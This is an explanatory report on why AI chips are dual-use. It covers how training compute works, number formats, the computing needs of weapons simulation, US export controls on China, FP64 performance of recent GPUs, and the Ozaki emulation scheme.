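# Military uses of AI training compute, and why chips with civilian and military uses are hard to control

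## What is AI training compute, and what makes it dual-use?

AI training compute is the processing power that developers use to build an AI model. They measure it in FLOP (arithmetic operations on non-integer numbers) and rate a machine by how many it performs each second (FLOP/s). Most of it comes from AI chips, which are processors that do many multiplications and additions at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games. Companies buy these chips by the thousand to train chatbots, translation software and image generators. A military can use the same chips to run the physics calculations behind weapons or to train its own models. Governments, especially the US government, have restricted their sale for this reason.

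### What happens in a training run

A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights, arranged in rectangular grids called matrices. Training starts with more or less random weights and repeats one cycle.

The chips take a batch of examples from the data, say passages of text in numerical form. They multiply those numbers by the first grid of weights, apply a simple function to the result, multiply by the next grid, and carry on through the layers until an output emerges, such as a guess at the next word. The software compares the guess with the word that really came next and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the guesses are bad. It then works backwards through the layers and calculates, for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. This backward pass is again mostly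 matrix multiplication. Last comes the adjustment:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Then the next batch arrives, and a large run goes through the cycle many thousands of times.

Nearly all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, and processing one example takes 100 million multiplications and about as many additions. None of these multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip with thousands of small arithmetic units can do many of them at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the GPU's advantage over the central processor of an ordinary computer. The matrices are also dense, meaning that most of their entries are not zero. Since 2017, NVIDIA, the US company that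 sells over 90% of data-centre GPUs, has built units called Tensor Cores into its chips specifically to multiply dense matrices. The first version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added a third in one cycle of the chip's clock.

When training ends, the weights stop changing. Running the finished model is called inference, and it needs only the forward half of the cycle. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but they judged that most AI compute already went to inference because users run popular models so often. The same chips can do both training and inference. An army that receives a finished model needs only enough chips to run it, whoever paid for the training.

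### Number formats, and a sum that goes wrong

A computer stores a non-integer number in a fixed number of bits, which appears in the format's name, so FP64 uses 64 bits and FP4 uses 4. FP64 holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, FP16 holds about three, and FP4 has only sixteen possible bit patterns. Halving the number of bits usually doubles a chip's speed, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, and halves the memory each number occupies. Moving up to FP64, however, cuts speed by much more than half, because AI customers seldom need it and NVIDIA has made it a low priority.

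A program that adds 1 to a running total ten thousand times shows why the extra bits matter. FP16 keeps eleven binary digits, enough for every whole number up to 2,048. Just above that, it can hold only even numbers. When the program adds 1 to 2,048, the true answer, 2,049, lies exactly between 2,048 and 2,050, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 2,048. Every later addition does the same, so the program finishes with 2,048 instead of 10,000. In FP64, which holds every whole number up to about nine quadrillion, the same program gets 10,000.

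Mikaitis and Woolfenden (2026), in *Analysis and Detection of Stagnation in Floating-Point Summation*, call this failure stagnation, which means that adding numbers greater than zero leaves the total unchanged. Physics simulations are vulnerable to it because at each small time step they add a small change to a much larger quantity. In one example from the paper, a simulated point should travel round a circle but drifts outwards when the time steps are long. Taking shorter steps, the usual cure for an inaccurate simulation, improves the path only up to a limit. Beyond that, in a 16-bit format with ordinary rounding, the changes become too small to register properly and the circle turns into an octagon.

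Besides a longer format, Mikaitis and Woolfenden list other remedies, including rounding up or down at random in the right proportions and summation methods that track the rounding error and feed it back in. A calculation can therefore give accurate answers without FP64 hardware, though FP64 is the simplest way to get them.

Training tolerates low-precision numbers much better. Each adjustment is a rough estimate from one batch of data, and later cycles can correct earlier errors. Rounding errors can still build up, because a matrix product is a collection of long sums. Chip designers therefore mix formats. NVIDIA's 2017 Tensor Cores, for example, could multiply in FP16 and keep the running total in FP32. NVIDIA's recent 4-bit format attaches a shared scaling factor to every block of sixteen numbers. The company reports accuracy often within about 1% of FP8, but it promotes the format mainly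 for inference.

### The parts of a training cluster

A single chip would take too long to finish a large training run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of runs above 10^26 operations. NVIDIA rates Blackwell Ultra, a data-centre chip from 2025, at 5 × 10^15 dense FP8 operations per second. At that speed, one chip would need about 630 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips would need 23 days, and somewhat longer in practice because chips do not sustain their rated peak. Developers therefore join chips into a cluster, a group that works as one system. They usually put the whole cluster in one large data centre, since sending data over long distances slows the work.

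Each Blackwell Ultra chip has 288 gigabytes of fast memory beside the processor to hold the weights and intermediate results. A model with 300 billion weights takes up 600 gigabytes in FP16 and roughly 150 in FP4, so the format can determine whether a finished model fits on one chip or has to be split across several. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips must also store the slope for each weight and, usually, some record of past adjustments.

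Memory bandwidth, the speed at which numbers travel between memory and processor, is as important as memory size. Blackwell Ultra can move 8 terabytes a second, or 8 trillion FP8 numbers, and could perform 5,000 trillion operations in the same time. To stay busy, the chip has to use each number it fetches about 600 times. Large matrix multiplications make this possible because the chip multiplies each entry of one matrix by a whole row of the other. A calculation that uses each number only a few times leaves most of the processor idle. The gap between processor speed and memory bandwidth has been growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of NVIDIA's data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years between the mid-2000s and 2025, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

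Training also depends on the links between chips. The chips in a cluster hold different parts of the model, or work on different batches, and have to exchange results in every cycle. NVIDIA lists the capacity of a Blackwell Ultra's links as 1.8 terabytes a second, counting both directions, which is less than a quarter of the chip's memory bandwidth. It sells the chips in racks of 72 with these links built in. If the links are slow, fast chips spend their time waiting for one another, so ten thousand good chips with poor connections make a much weaker training machine than the same chips with fast ones.

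### Dual use, and two routes to military use

EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the European Union's definition of dual-use items, which covers anything with both civil and military uses, including software and technology. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for such goods, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* also defines dual-use items by their civil and military applications, and adds terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

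Both definitions classify an item by what it can do, not by what its owner does with it. Many ordinary goods have some military use, so a government needs a further reason to restrict a dual-use item. For AI chips, the reason is partly that they have so many uses, and partly that changing their use requires no change to the hardware. An engineer can switch a chip from running a bank's chatbot to simulating a missile by loading different software.

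Training compute can serve military purposes directly or indirectly. A weapons laboratory or military contractor can use the chips directly to run physics simulations, such as simulations of air flowing over a missile. These need not involve AI. The chips can also serve the military indirectly by training a model that it then uses, perhaps to pick out radar signals, plan supply lines or find weaknesses in an enemy's computer network.

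The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited both indirect and direct military uses as grounds for its first broad controls on AI chips. In the background to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wrote that China was using advanced computing indirectly, to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics and to improve autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and directly, for calculations in the design and testing of nuclear weapons, hypersonic weapons and other missiles. These are a government's stated reasons for a rule, so they deserve some caution as evidence. The most specific precedent in that background is from 2015, when BIS restricted four Chinese organisations over supercomputers it believed were used for nuclear explosive work. That precedent supports the direct route and predates the boom in AI chips.

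Simulation and AI training make different demands on hardware. Simulation codes generally need either 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which AI chip designers increasingly neglect, or a way to do without it. Training uses lower-precision number formats, which AI chips handle very well. A chip can therefore be excellent for one use and mediocre for the other, and a reader cannot tell which from a single speed rating.

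The two routes also differ in how much compute a military needs, and for how long. On the direct route, a laboratory needs chips to run simulations for as long as it designs or maintains weapons. On the indirect route, training the model takes a lot of compute at the start, but copies of the finished model run on far less. Some useful military models are also small to begin with. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, say specialised military AI probably needs other approaches because it can pose major risks with little compute.

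A government can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, but trained models, data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. Keeping chips out of a weapons laboratory hinders the direct route to military use, at least while the laboratory has no other supply. On the indirect route, a civilian company can train a model in a civilian data centre for ordinary commercial reasons, and the armed forces can then obtain a copy. A check on who is buying the chips would find nothing wrong at the time of sale.

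Some projects combine simulation with AI training. A laboratory can train a neural network on the results of its simulations, then use the network to predict further results quickly. Such a project needs high-precision arithmetic for the simulations and low-precision arithmetic for the training.

### Export licences, and why China dominates the evidence

The International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses* defines an export licence as a government document that permits a specific export transaction. About 95% of the items exported from the United States don't need one. Whether a dual-use item needs a licence from BIS depends on its technical characteristics, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that BIS can control exports through lists of items, lists of restricted organisations,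 or end-use controls. End-use controls can apply to an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or is aware of a high probability, that it will go into something like a missile or a nuclear weapon.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may approve the sale of a chip that requires an export licence, and much depends on the review policy it has announced. Until January 2026, it reviewed applications to sell chips like NVIDIA's H200 to China under a presumption of denial. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips below set limits on processing speed and memory bandwidth. The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 6,500, while Blackwell Ultra's is 8,000. In November 2026, BIS tightened the rules on remote computing. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud*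 (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they are bound for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Earlier controls had mostly focused on where the physical chips went.

Most of the public evidence concerns US controls on China. American companies design the leading chips, so the US government can restrict their export. Its main worry is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, along with military-civil fusion, a Chinese government policy that seeks to turn commercial advances in chips and AI to military purposes. *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, lists that policy as one of the concerns behind the controls. BIS said in 2022 that the policy makes it harder to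 tell which items are meant for restricted uses. Some experts go further, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021), and hold that China's approach undermines a basic assumption of US export control, that military and civilian buyers are clearly distinct.

Because the PLA does not publish an inventory of its chips, much of what outsiders know about Chinese military computing comes from US officials, who are arguing for a policy when they publish the reasons for their rules, and from researchers who piece together public evidence.

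## What do weapons programmes simulate, and how much computing does it take?

Weapons designers use simulations to predict how an object will behave before anyone builds, flies or detonates it. The simulations that government laboratories describe publicly are mostly of four kinds: air flowing around missiles, materials under shock, particles and radiation passing through matter, and the ageing of stored warheads. Civilian scientists and engineers solve the same equations for other purposes.

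### Cells, time steps and a factor of sixteen

A typical code divides space into small cells and stores a few numbers for each one, such as density, temperature and velocity. It advances time by a short step, calculates how much mass and energy each cell exchanges with its neighbours, updates the numbers and starts again. *Requirements for ASCI*, a 2003 JASON report by Schwitters, Abarbanel and colleagues, describes US nuclear weapons codes that work this way, with up to billions of grid points. JASON is a group of scientists who advise the US government, and ASCI was the nuclear laboratories' simulation programme.

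Smaller cells give a sharper picture at a steep price. Take a cube with 100 cells along each edge, or 1 million cells in all, and run it for 1,000 steps. The computer performs 1 billion cell updates. Now halve the width of the cells. Each edge has 200 cells, so the cube holds 8 million. The time step usually has to halve as well, because in most codes of this type a pressure wave must not cross more than about one cell per step, or the errors grow until the result is nonsense. Covering the same period therefore takes 2,000 steps, and the total rises to 16 billion updates:

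2 × 2 × 2 (space) × 2 (time) = 16

Making the cells ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as much computing. A laboratory whose computer is sixteen times slower can run the same problem in the same time with cells twice as wide, or keep the cell size and wait sixteen times as long. Programmers can reduce the computing needed by using fine cells only where the most important physics happens. In the exploding-star simulations featured in Berkeley Lab's *Science at Scale*, some runs refined only 12.5% of the volume.

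A single run doesn't show how much the answer depends on inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as the strength of a metal at extreme pressure. Designers therefore change an input, run the code again and compare the results. Trying three values for each of ten uncertain inputs, in every combination, would take 59,049 runs, so they run only a sample. Schwitters and colleagues thought long series of similar runs improved understanding more than one giant calculation, because designers can see from the series which inputs matter. "Baselining", in which the laboratories try to reproduce past nuclear tests with one consistent set of physics, was among the most demanding work they found. It could cover hundreds of tests, with many runs for each.

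### What the codes calculate

Aerodynamic codes calculate the pressure, friction and heat that moving air produces on a surface. Air slows down in a very thin layer next to a missile's skin. This layer controls much of the drag and heating, so the grid needs far thinner cells there than elsewhere. The air in front of hypersonic vehicles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound, can get hot enough for its molecules to break apart, and the code then also has to calculate the chemical reactions in each cell.

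Aircraft and spacecraft engineers use the same equations. *Designing the Third World Bomb* (Wisconsin Academy Review, 1990), an article opposing supercomputer exports, mentions a racing yacht's hull and the space shuttle's main engine as civilian products of the technique. Its main concern is that calculating airflow around an aircraft's nose and wings is basically the same problem as calculating it around a missile's nose and fins, so an aircraft company with a supercomputer could work on either.

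Shock codes simulate impacts and explosions, in which solid metal can flow, crack or melt within millionths of a second. Planetary scientists use closely related mathematics for meteorite craters, and mining engineers use it for blasting. Metal is hard to simulate partly because it consists of tiny crystals, each stiffer in some directions than in others. Cells a thousandth of a millimetre wide would be small enough to represent the crystals, but a one-centimetre cube of metal would then need a trillion cells. The laboratories instead use larger cells with approximate models of what happens inside them, and adjust those models to match experiments.

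Explosives are one example of how greater accuracy requires more computing. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of the US nuclear laboratories' future computing needs, discusses them at length because much of the subject is unclassified. The theory of detonation that needs the least computing treats the burning zone as infinitely thin. It is often right to within 1–2% for gases, but later experiments found errors of 10–15% in quantities such as pressure. Errors of that size are acceptable for quarrying, but nuclear weapons require more accuracy because chemical explosives start the nuclear reactions, and small early errors can grow into large errors in the energy released. Better theories need more computing, and they are hard to check because solid explosives are opaque, which makes it difficult to measure what happens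 inside them.

Transport codes simulate how neutrons and radiation travel through matter, scatter and react. They need more than a few numbers per cell, because they must also track the particles' direction and energy. With only ten directions and ten energy bands, each cell needs 100 numbers for the particles alone. Reactor engineers do the same calculation to protect a plant's staff, medical physicists to plan radiotherapy, and astrophysicists to study stars. Fusion researchers have related problems that can be just as large. *Simulating Laser-Plasma Interaction in Experiments*, a paper on laser-fusion research at Livermore, reports that runs with two or three interacting laser beams needed over 200 billion cells and took several weeks.

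Ageing differs from the other three because it takes decades, as metals, plastics and explosives slowly change in storage. Manufacturers also stop making some of the original materials, so a refurbished warhead may contain parts that differ from those in the certified design. Researchers first estimate how a material has changed, using experiments and calculations on groups of atoms. They then put the changed material into the shock and transport codes to see whether the weapon would still work. No single run can cover both atomic vibrations, which take less than a trillionth of a second, and corrosion, which takes years. Defects also increase the computing needed, because a crack on one side breaks the symmetry that would otherwise let programmers model the weapon in fewer dimensions. Civilian engineers face similar questions about old reactor vessels and aircraft frames.

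### From desk calculators to stockpile stewardship

The first nuclear weapons required very little computing by present standards. The Manhattan Project's scientists used the calculating machines of the 1940s to judge whether a bomb was feasible in size and weight. ENIAC, an early electronic computer, was meant to calculate ballistic tables during the war but came too late. According to the historian Seidel, its first task was a calculation for Los Alamos on Edward Teller's design for a thermonuclear weapon.

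For decades afterwards, designers relied on nuclear tests to make up for the limits of their computers. Early codes treated a weapon as if it varied in only one dimension, or was symmetrical about an axis, and designers adjusted the codes until they matched the results of underground explosions. According to the National Academies, codes adjusted in this way could predict the effect of small changes to a tested design, but not of large ones. Faster computers reduced the amount of testing. The Wisconsin Academy Review article quotes an Energy Department estimate that designing the explosive part of a 1955-era weapon took about 180 physical tests, and that by 1990 fewer than five were needed. The article argued for controls, but the estimate came from the department that ran the weapons laboratories.

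The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, dates the Stockpile Stewardship Program to 1995. The program maintains nuclear weapons through smaller experiments, inspection and simulation instead of explosive tests. Designers could no longer resolve a doubt about an old warhead by exploding one. Their most important doubts were about ageing parts and new materials, which fell outside the conditions for which they had adjusted their simulation codes. They needed three-dimensional codes with more physics and fewer adjustments, which required much faster computers.

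In 1998 the fastest computer ran at 1.8 teraflops (trillion operations a second). *Computer Simulations in Support of National Security* (1998), in Livermore's magazine Science & Technology Review, set out a need for at least 100 teraflops by 2004. IBM eventually built a machine for the programme that scored 111 teraflops by a formula in the contract and 60.5 on the standard benchmark, Tech Monitor reported. By then the estimated need had grown. In 2003 Schwitters and colleagues expected the most demanding jobs to need 1,000 teraflops within ten years, and warned against treating that as a plateau. Twenty years later the laboratories had passed that level many times over, and the National Academies still found problems that would take more than an exaflop (a million teraflops) to solve fully.

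No fixed amount of computing is enough. The National Academies distinguish between simulating every relevant scale of length and time, which no computer can do, and testing different assumptions against experiments, which laboratories do routinely. Between those two, a laboratory can use almost any increase in speed. Because halving the width of the cells takes sixteen times as much computing, detail has also improved less since 1998 than the growth in speed suggests. A computer a million times faster, with all the extra speed used for detail, makes cells only about 32 times narrower.

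### El Capitan, Mission and the AI clusters

The main US machine for this work is El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024), it helps maintain ageing warheads and develop new ones, the W87-1 and W93. The technical page *El Capitan* lists 44,544 AMD chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor, and a peak power draw of 34.8 megawatts.

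TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), from the organisation that ranks supercomputers, lists El Capitan at 1.809 exaflops in FP64, measured on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large dense set of equations. On a second benchmark, whose mostly empty matrices are more like those in many physics codes, El Capitan reaches only 17.41 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), or 0.6% of its rated FP64 peak. The processors spend most of that test waiting for data. Schwitters and colleagues found the same problem in the weapons codes of 2003, which ran at between 0.5% and 15% of a machine's peak speed.

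Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico is getting a machine called Mission, built by HPE and NVIDIA. Nobody has published its total speed. *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026), from the laboratory's newsletter, describes three parts. Ranger has no GPUs and will run the most complex three-dimensional simulations, whose irregular use of memory suits ordinary processors better. Sandstone has GPUs and will run medium-sized simulations and train AI models with more than 500 billion weights. Starlight, with 72 GPUs to a rack, is mainly for running trained AI models. Starlight is scheduled to arrive in November 2026 and the other two parts in September 2027, with classified work due to start in March 2028.

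Mission's designers have emphasised shortening the wait for results. Los Alamos National Laboratory expects its largest simulations to take days instead of months, according to its project page, *ATS-5*. Those simulations currently run on Crossroads, which TechRadar's *Nothing personal* lists as a 30-petaflop machine, about one-sixtieth as fast as El Capitan. A nuclear laboratory can therefore do serious work on a computer much slower than the fastest machines, if it can wait longer for results.

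AI companies rarely submit their clusters to the FP64 ranking, so the last row of the table scales up the ratings of Rubin chips to a cluster of 100,000. Companies have been building clusters with at least that many AI chips since 2024. NVIDIA (2026) rates a rack of 144 Rubins, the type of chip in Sandstone and Starlight, at 5 petaflops in FP64. Los Alamos lists each chip at 35 petaflops in FP8, but that rating assumes the chip can skip some zeros. NVIDIA's ratings for dense matrices are usually half as high.

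| Speed in exaflops | FP64, measured on Linpack | FP64, rated peak | Lower precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (Livermore) | 1.809 | 2.821 | 16.7, measured, mixed precision |
| LineShine (Shenzhen, China) | 2.198 | 2.736 | 7.92, measured, mixed precision |
| Eagle (Microsoft, NVIDIA H100 chips) | 0.561 | 0.847 | not given |
| 100,000 Rubin chips (calculated) | – | about 3.5 | about 3,500, rated peak, FP8 with zeros skipped |

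On paper, such a cluster would be slightly faster than El Capitan in FP64 and hundreds of times faster at low precision, although the low-precision comparison uses the cluster's rated peak and El Capitan's measured result. These figures don't show how much of the low-precision speed a physics code could use.

Weapons simulation and AI training differ less in total operations than in computing speed. In a full year at its Linpack speed, El Capitan would perform about 6 × 10^25 FP64 operations. That is a little over half the number in a training run of 10^26 operations, though most of the training operations would be at much lower precision. At its speed on the second benchmark, El Capitan would perform about a hundredth as many operations in a year.

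### Does denying computers prevent nuclear weapons?

In the 1990s, when supercomputers were the disputed export, specialists argued about how much computing weapons programmes need. Even the Wisconsin Academy Review article, which opposed sales to Brazil, Israel and India, accepted that a country could make its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer. It argued that a supercomputer lets a country with little money make lighter, more efficient warheads with very few tests, and design the missiles to carry them.

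Others doubted that exports of these computers could be controlled. In a 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University argued that computers performing 4,000 to 5,000 million theoretical operations a second were already uncontrollable worldwide, and that this level would rise to 7,000 million by 1997. (A present-day smartphone is far faster.) The government relaxed its limits in January 1996. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, criticised the decision in *Export Controls* (1998). It found that the Stanford researchers had offered no empirical evidence that the computers were uncontrollable, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them, although that was part of their task. Goodman said this was because the government did not collect the data.

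An Energy Department study partly filled that gap in June 1998, more than two years after the decision. According to GAO's summary, the value of a fast computer depends on how complex the weapon is and, above all, on whether the country has good test data. A new nuclear state could probably make only simple weapons, for which personal computers were adequate. China stood to gain the most, especially under a test ban. Russia would gain less because it had so much testing experience. India and Pakistan could make better use of fast computers after both carried out tests in May 1998.

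Test data made computers less valuable to Russia but more valuable to India. This is probably because a code needs some test results before anyone can trust it, but a country with a great many results has less left to calculate. China was in between, with about 45 tests before it stopped testing in 1996, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States.

In 1996 and 1997, American computers reached Russian nuclear laboratories without the required licences, and an IBM subsidiary later paid a fine of $8.5 million for export violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Rein In Technology Exports* (1997), an opinion article, described one set of Silicon Graphics machines as about ten times as powerful as anything Russia had before. Ten times the speed lets a three-dimensional code use cells about 1.8 times narrower, which is an improvement but hardly a new capability for a country with Russia's test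 record. The Russians could also have used the extra speed for more runs, which may have been more useful to them.

The National Academies concluded in 2023 that, without underground tests, any significant change to the stockpile requires detailed simulation. Twenty years earlier, Schwitters and colleagues had argued that no foreseeable calculation could replace experiment, because scientists did not understand some of the physics well enough to program it. Designers in a country with fast computers but no test data and few experimental facilities would therefore have little reason to trust their simulations, however precise the results.

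Schwitters and colleagues also studied what happens when a weapons programme runs short of computers, which is the closest thing in the public record to a test of denial. They modelled a budget cut that stretched out purchases and, for several years, left the US laboratories with less than a third of the computing they needed. They judged that postponing the few very large jobs carried a moderate risk. The serious harm came from having too little total computing for everyday runs, which would delay the programme or push managers into expensive precautions. This suggests that denial can slow a modernisation programme, and that blocking large numbers of chips would matter more than blocking the single fastest machine. But the result depends on American standards of proof, and a government willing to accept more doubt about its warheads could manage with less computing.

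The number of chips involved is small by the standards of the AI industry. Six of NVIDIA's 144-chip racks, fewer than 900 chips in total, would match the 30 petaflops of Crossroads in rated FP64 speed, but would probably be slower on the irregular codes for which Los Alamos chose ordinary processors. An export rule would have to stop shipments that small to make a large difference to a laboratory with no other supply.

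China has a source of computing for FP64 simulation besides AI chips. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, uses custom processors and no GPUs. It entered the TOP500 ranking in first place in June 2026, ahead of El Capitan, and was still first in November (TOP500, 2026). Its place on a public list is not evidence that weapons designers use it, and a warhead laboratory would probably want its own classified machine. For FP64 simulation, though, a ban on AI chips in 2026 does not return China to its position in the 1990s, when it had to import fast computers or assemble them from American processors.

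## Can chips built for AI run weapons simulations?

All the leading data-centre GPUs can do FP64 arithmetic, so any of them can technically run a weapons simulation, but their speed varies by model. NVIDIA's B300 (also known as Blackwell Ultra), released in 2025, is more than twice as fast as the 2022 H100 in FP8, but the H100 is more than 25 times as fast in FP64. Software can recover some of the lost speed by combining many low-precision calculations into FP64 results, but specialists disagree about how many simulations this would help.

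### FP64 speed, chip by chip

A GPU has general arithmetic units, which can compute any formula, and matrix units, such as NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, which only multiply dense matrices. A chip can therefore have two FP64 speeds, and most simulation codes can use only the general units. The table gives peak ratings from NVIDIA and AMD, its main competitor, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros.

| Peak speed in teraflops | FP64, general | FP64, matrix | FP8, matrix | FP8 speed divided by general FP64 speed |
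|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 34 | 67 | 1,979 | 58 |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 40 | about 40 | 4,500 | about 110 |
| NVIDIA B300 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 | 4,500 | about 3,500 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 33 | 200, by emulation | 17,500 | 530 |
| AMD MI355X | 78.6 | 78.6 | 5,000 | 64 |
| AMD MI455X | 5 | 5 | 20,100 | 4,020 |

Some of these ratings vary slightly with the server. NVIDIA's current listing for a server with eight B200s works out to 37 teraflops of FP64 per chip, and the GB300, the version of the B300 used in full racks, reaches 5,000 teraflops in FP8.

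The B200 and B300 share a basic architecture. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that NVIDIA rebalanced the B300's matrix units for its 4-bit format, which cut FP64 speed by about 97%. Rubin, the 2026 chip, returns to roughly the H100's general FP64 speed, but NVIDIA lists no faster hardware mode for FP64 matrices. The 200 teraflops in the table come from emulation, in which software assembles an FP64 answer from low-precision arithmetic.

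AMD now offers separate chips for AI (the MI455X) and science (the MI430X). The MI430X will have 288 teraflops of FP64 in hardware, according to TechRadar's *AMD says the MI430X is the fastest FP64 GPU ever built*. AMD plans to ship the first units in early 2027, and until then its comparisons between the MI430X and rival chips rest on engineering projections.

These differences change how many chips a weapons laboratory would need. Matching the Crossroads supercomputer at Los Alamos would take about 900 H100s or a similar number of Rubins, but more than 23,000 B300s, even if the code could use the chips' full rated speed.

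### The roofline model

Engineers use the roofline model to estimate how far slow memory will hold a program below the chip's rated speed. It needs one fact about the program, which is how many operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The roofline model gets its name from its graph, where speed rises with the number of operations per byte and then levels off at the chip's peak.

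One example is a simulation of heat spreading through a block of metal that is divided into small cells. At each time step, a cell's new temperature depends on its old temperature and those of its six neighbours. The chip adds up the six neighbours' temperatures (five additions), multiplies that total and the cell's own temperature by constants (two multiplications), and adds the two results, which makes eight operations. The neighbours' temperatures are usually still on the chip from the previous cells, so for each cell the chip reads one 8-byte number from memory and writes one back. It therefore does eight operations for every 16 bytes it moves, or 0.5 operations per byte.

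The B300's memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, enough for 4 teraflops of this work, but its general units can do only 1.3 teraflops. The H100's slower memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, enough for 1.7 teraflops, which is only a twentieth of the chip's FP64 speed. The older H100 therefore runs this program faster.

The next table repeats the calculation for other chips, and for a program that does 10 operations per byte, as a simulation might if it had to compute complicated chemistry in every cell. The bottleneck is in brackets.

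| Achievable FP64 speed in teraflops | 0.5 operations per byte | 10 operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.7 (memory) | 34 (both about equal) |
| B300 | 1.3 (arithmetic) | 1.3 (arithmetic) |
| Rubin | 11 (memory) | 33 (arithmetic) |
| MI355X | 4 (memory) | 79 (arithmetic) |
| MI455X | 5 (arithmetic) | 5 (arithmetic) |

Rubin does well at 0.5 operations per byte because its memory delivers 22 terabytes a second. (NVIDIA lists 19.2 for the chips in its 72-GPU rack, which would bring the 11 down to 9.6.)

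Chip makers can use this model to defend the decline of FP64, because extra FP64 units would sit idle if most simulations are limited by memory. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) tested that defence in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*. They ran 47 configurations of 11 scientific programs on AMD's MI350X and MI355X and plotted 131 kernels, the pieces of code that do most of the computation. Most of the kernels were limited by memory, but the bottleneck depends on the chip as well as the program. An MI355X can do arithmetic fast enough to keep up with its memory until a program needs about 10 operations per byte. That limit is 1.5 on Rubin and 0.21 on the MI455X. Świrydowicz and colleagues projected that arithmetic would limit about 50 of the 131 kernels on Rubin and roughly 100 on the MI455X. The B300's limit is even lower, at 0.16, so it would presumably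 do no better than the MI455X.

A program limited by arithmetic on Rubin can still run faster than it did on an earlier chip. A kernel that does 2 operations per byte reaches 16 teraflops on an MI355X, where memory is the limit, and 33 on a Rubin, where arithmetic is the limit. On these ratings, Rubin beats the MI355X for any program below about 4 operations per byte, and it roughly equals or beats the H100 in general FP64 work at any number of operations per byte. The projection is much worse for the MI455X and the B300.

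### How 8-bit arithmetic can give 64-bit answers

Emulation relies mainly on the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and three colleagues published in 2012. It resembles long multiplication at school. Suppose a machine can multiply only single digits and has to work out 47 × 36. It splits the numbers into 4 and 7, and 3 and 6, and multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other:

4 × 3 = 12, worth 1,200
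4 × 6 = 24, worth 240
7 × 3 = 21, worth 210
7 × 6 = 42, worth 42

The total is exactly 1,692, even though the machine only multiplied single digits. If a rough answer is enough, it can skip 7 × 6 and get 1,650.

The Ozaki scheme does this to whole matrices. The software first scales each row of the first matrix, and each column of the second, by a power of two, so that digits in the same position have the same place value across that row or column. It then cuts every entry into slices. An FP64 number has 53 significant binary digits and an 8-bit integer holds about seven of them plus a sign, so seven or eight slices are enough for FP64 quality. One low-precision matrix holds the leading slice of every entry, another holds the next slice, and so on. The chip multiplies these matrices on its fast 8-bit units. This step involves no rounding, because the matrices contain whole numbers and the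 chip keeps the running totals in a longer format. Finally, the software shifts each product to its proper place and adds the products together.

The drawback is the number of multiplications. With eight slices of each matrix, there are 64 pairs to multiply. About 36 remain after skipping the pairs that affect only digits beyond the end of an FP64 number, as with 7 × 6 above.

In 2025, Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura published a version that needs less computation and uses remainders instead of slices. Dividing 47 by 5, 7, 8 and 9 leaves remainders of 2, 5, 7 and 2. Dividing 36 by the same numbers leaves 1, 1, 4 and 0. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 2, 5, 28 and 0, and dividing these by 5, 7, 8 and 9 leaves 2, 5, 4 and 0. The only whole number from 0 to 2,519 that leaves those remainders is 1,692, which is 47 × 36. The limit is 2,519 because 5 × 7 × 8 × 9 = 2,520. This is the Chinese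 remainder theorem, which works as long as no two of the divisors, called moduli, share a factor greater than 1.

Both methods take four multiplications in this small example, but remainders take fewer for longer numbers, because each remainder is multiplied by only one other, while each slice is multiplied by many. The product of two 53-digit binary numbers has up to 106 digits, and summing a few thousand such products adds about 12 more. A modulus close to 256 accounts for about eight binary digits, so the method needs about 15 moduli. Świrydowicz and colleagues give 15 or 16 for 8-bit integers, depending on how widely the entries vary in size. The remainder method therefore takes 15 or 16 matrix multiplications, compared with about 36 for slices.

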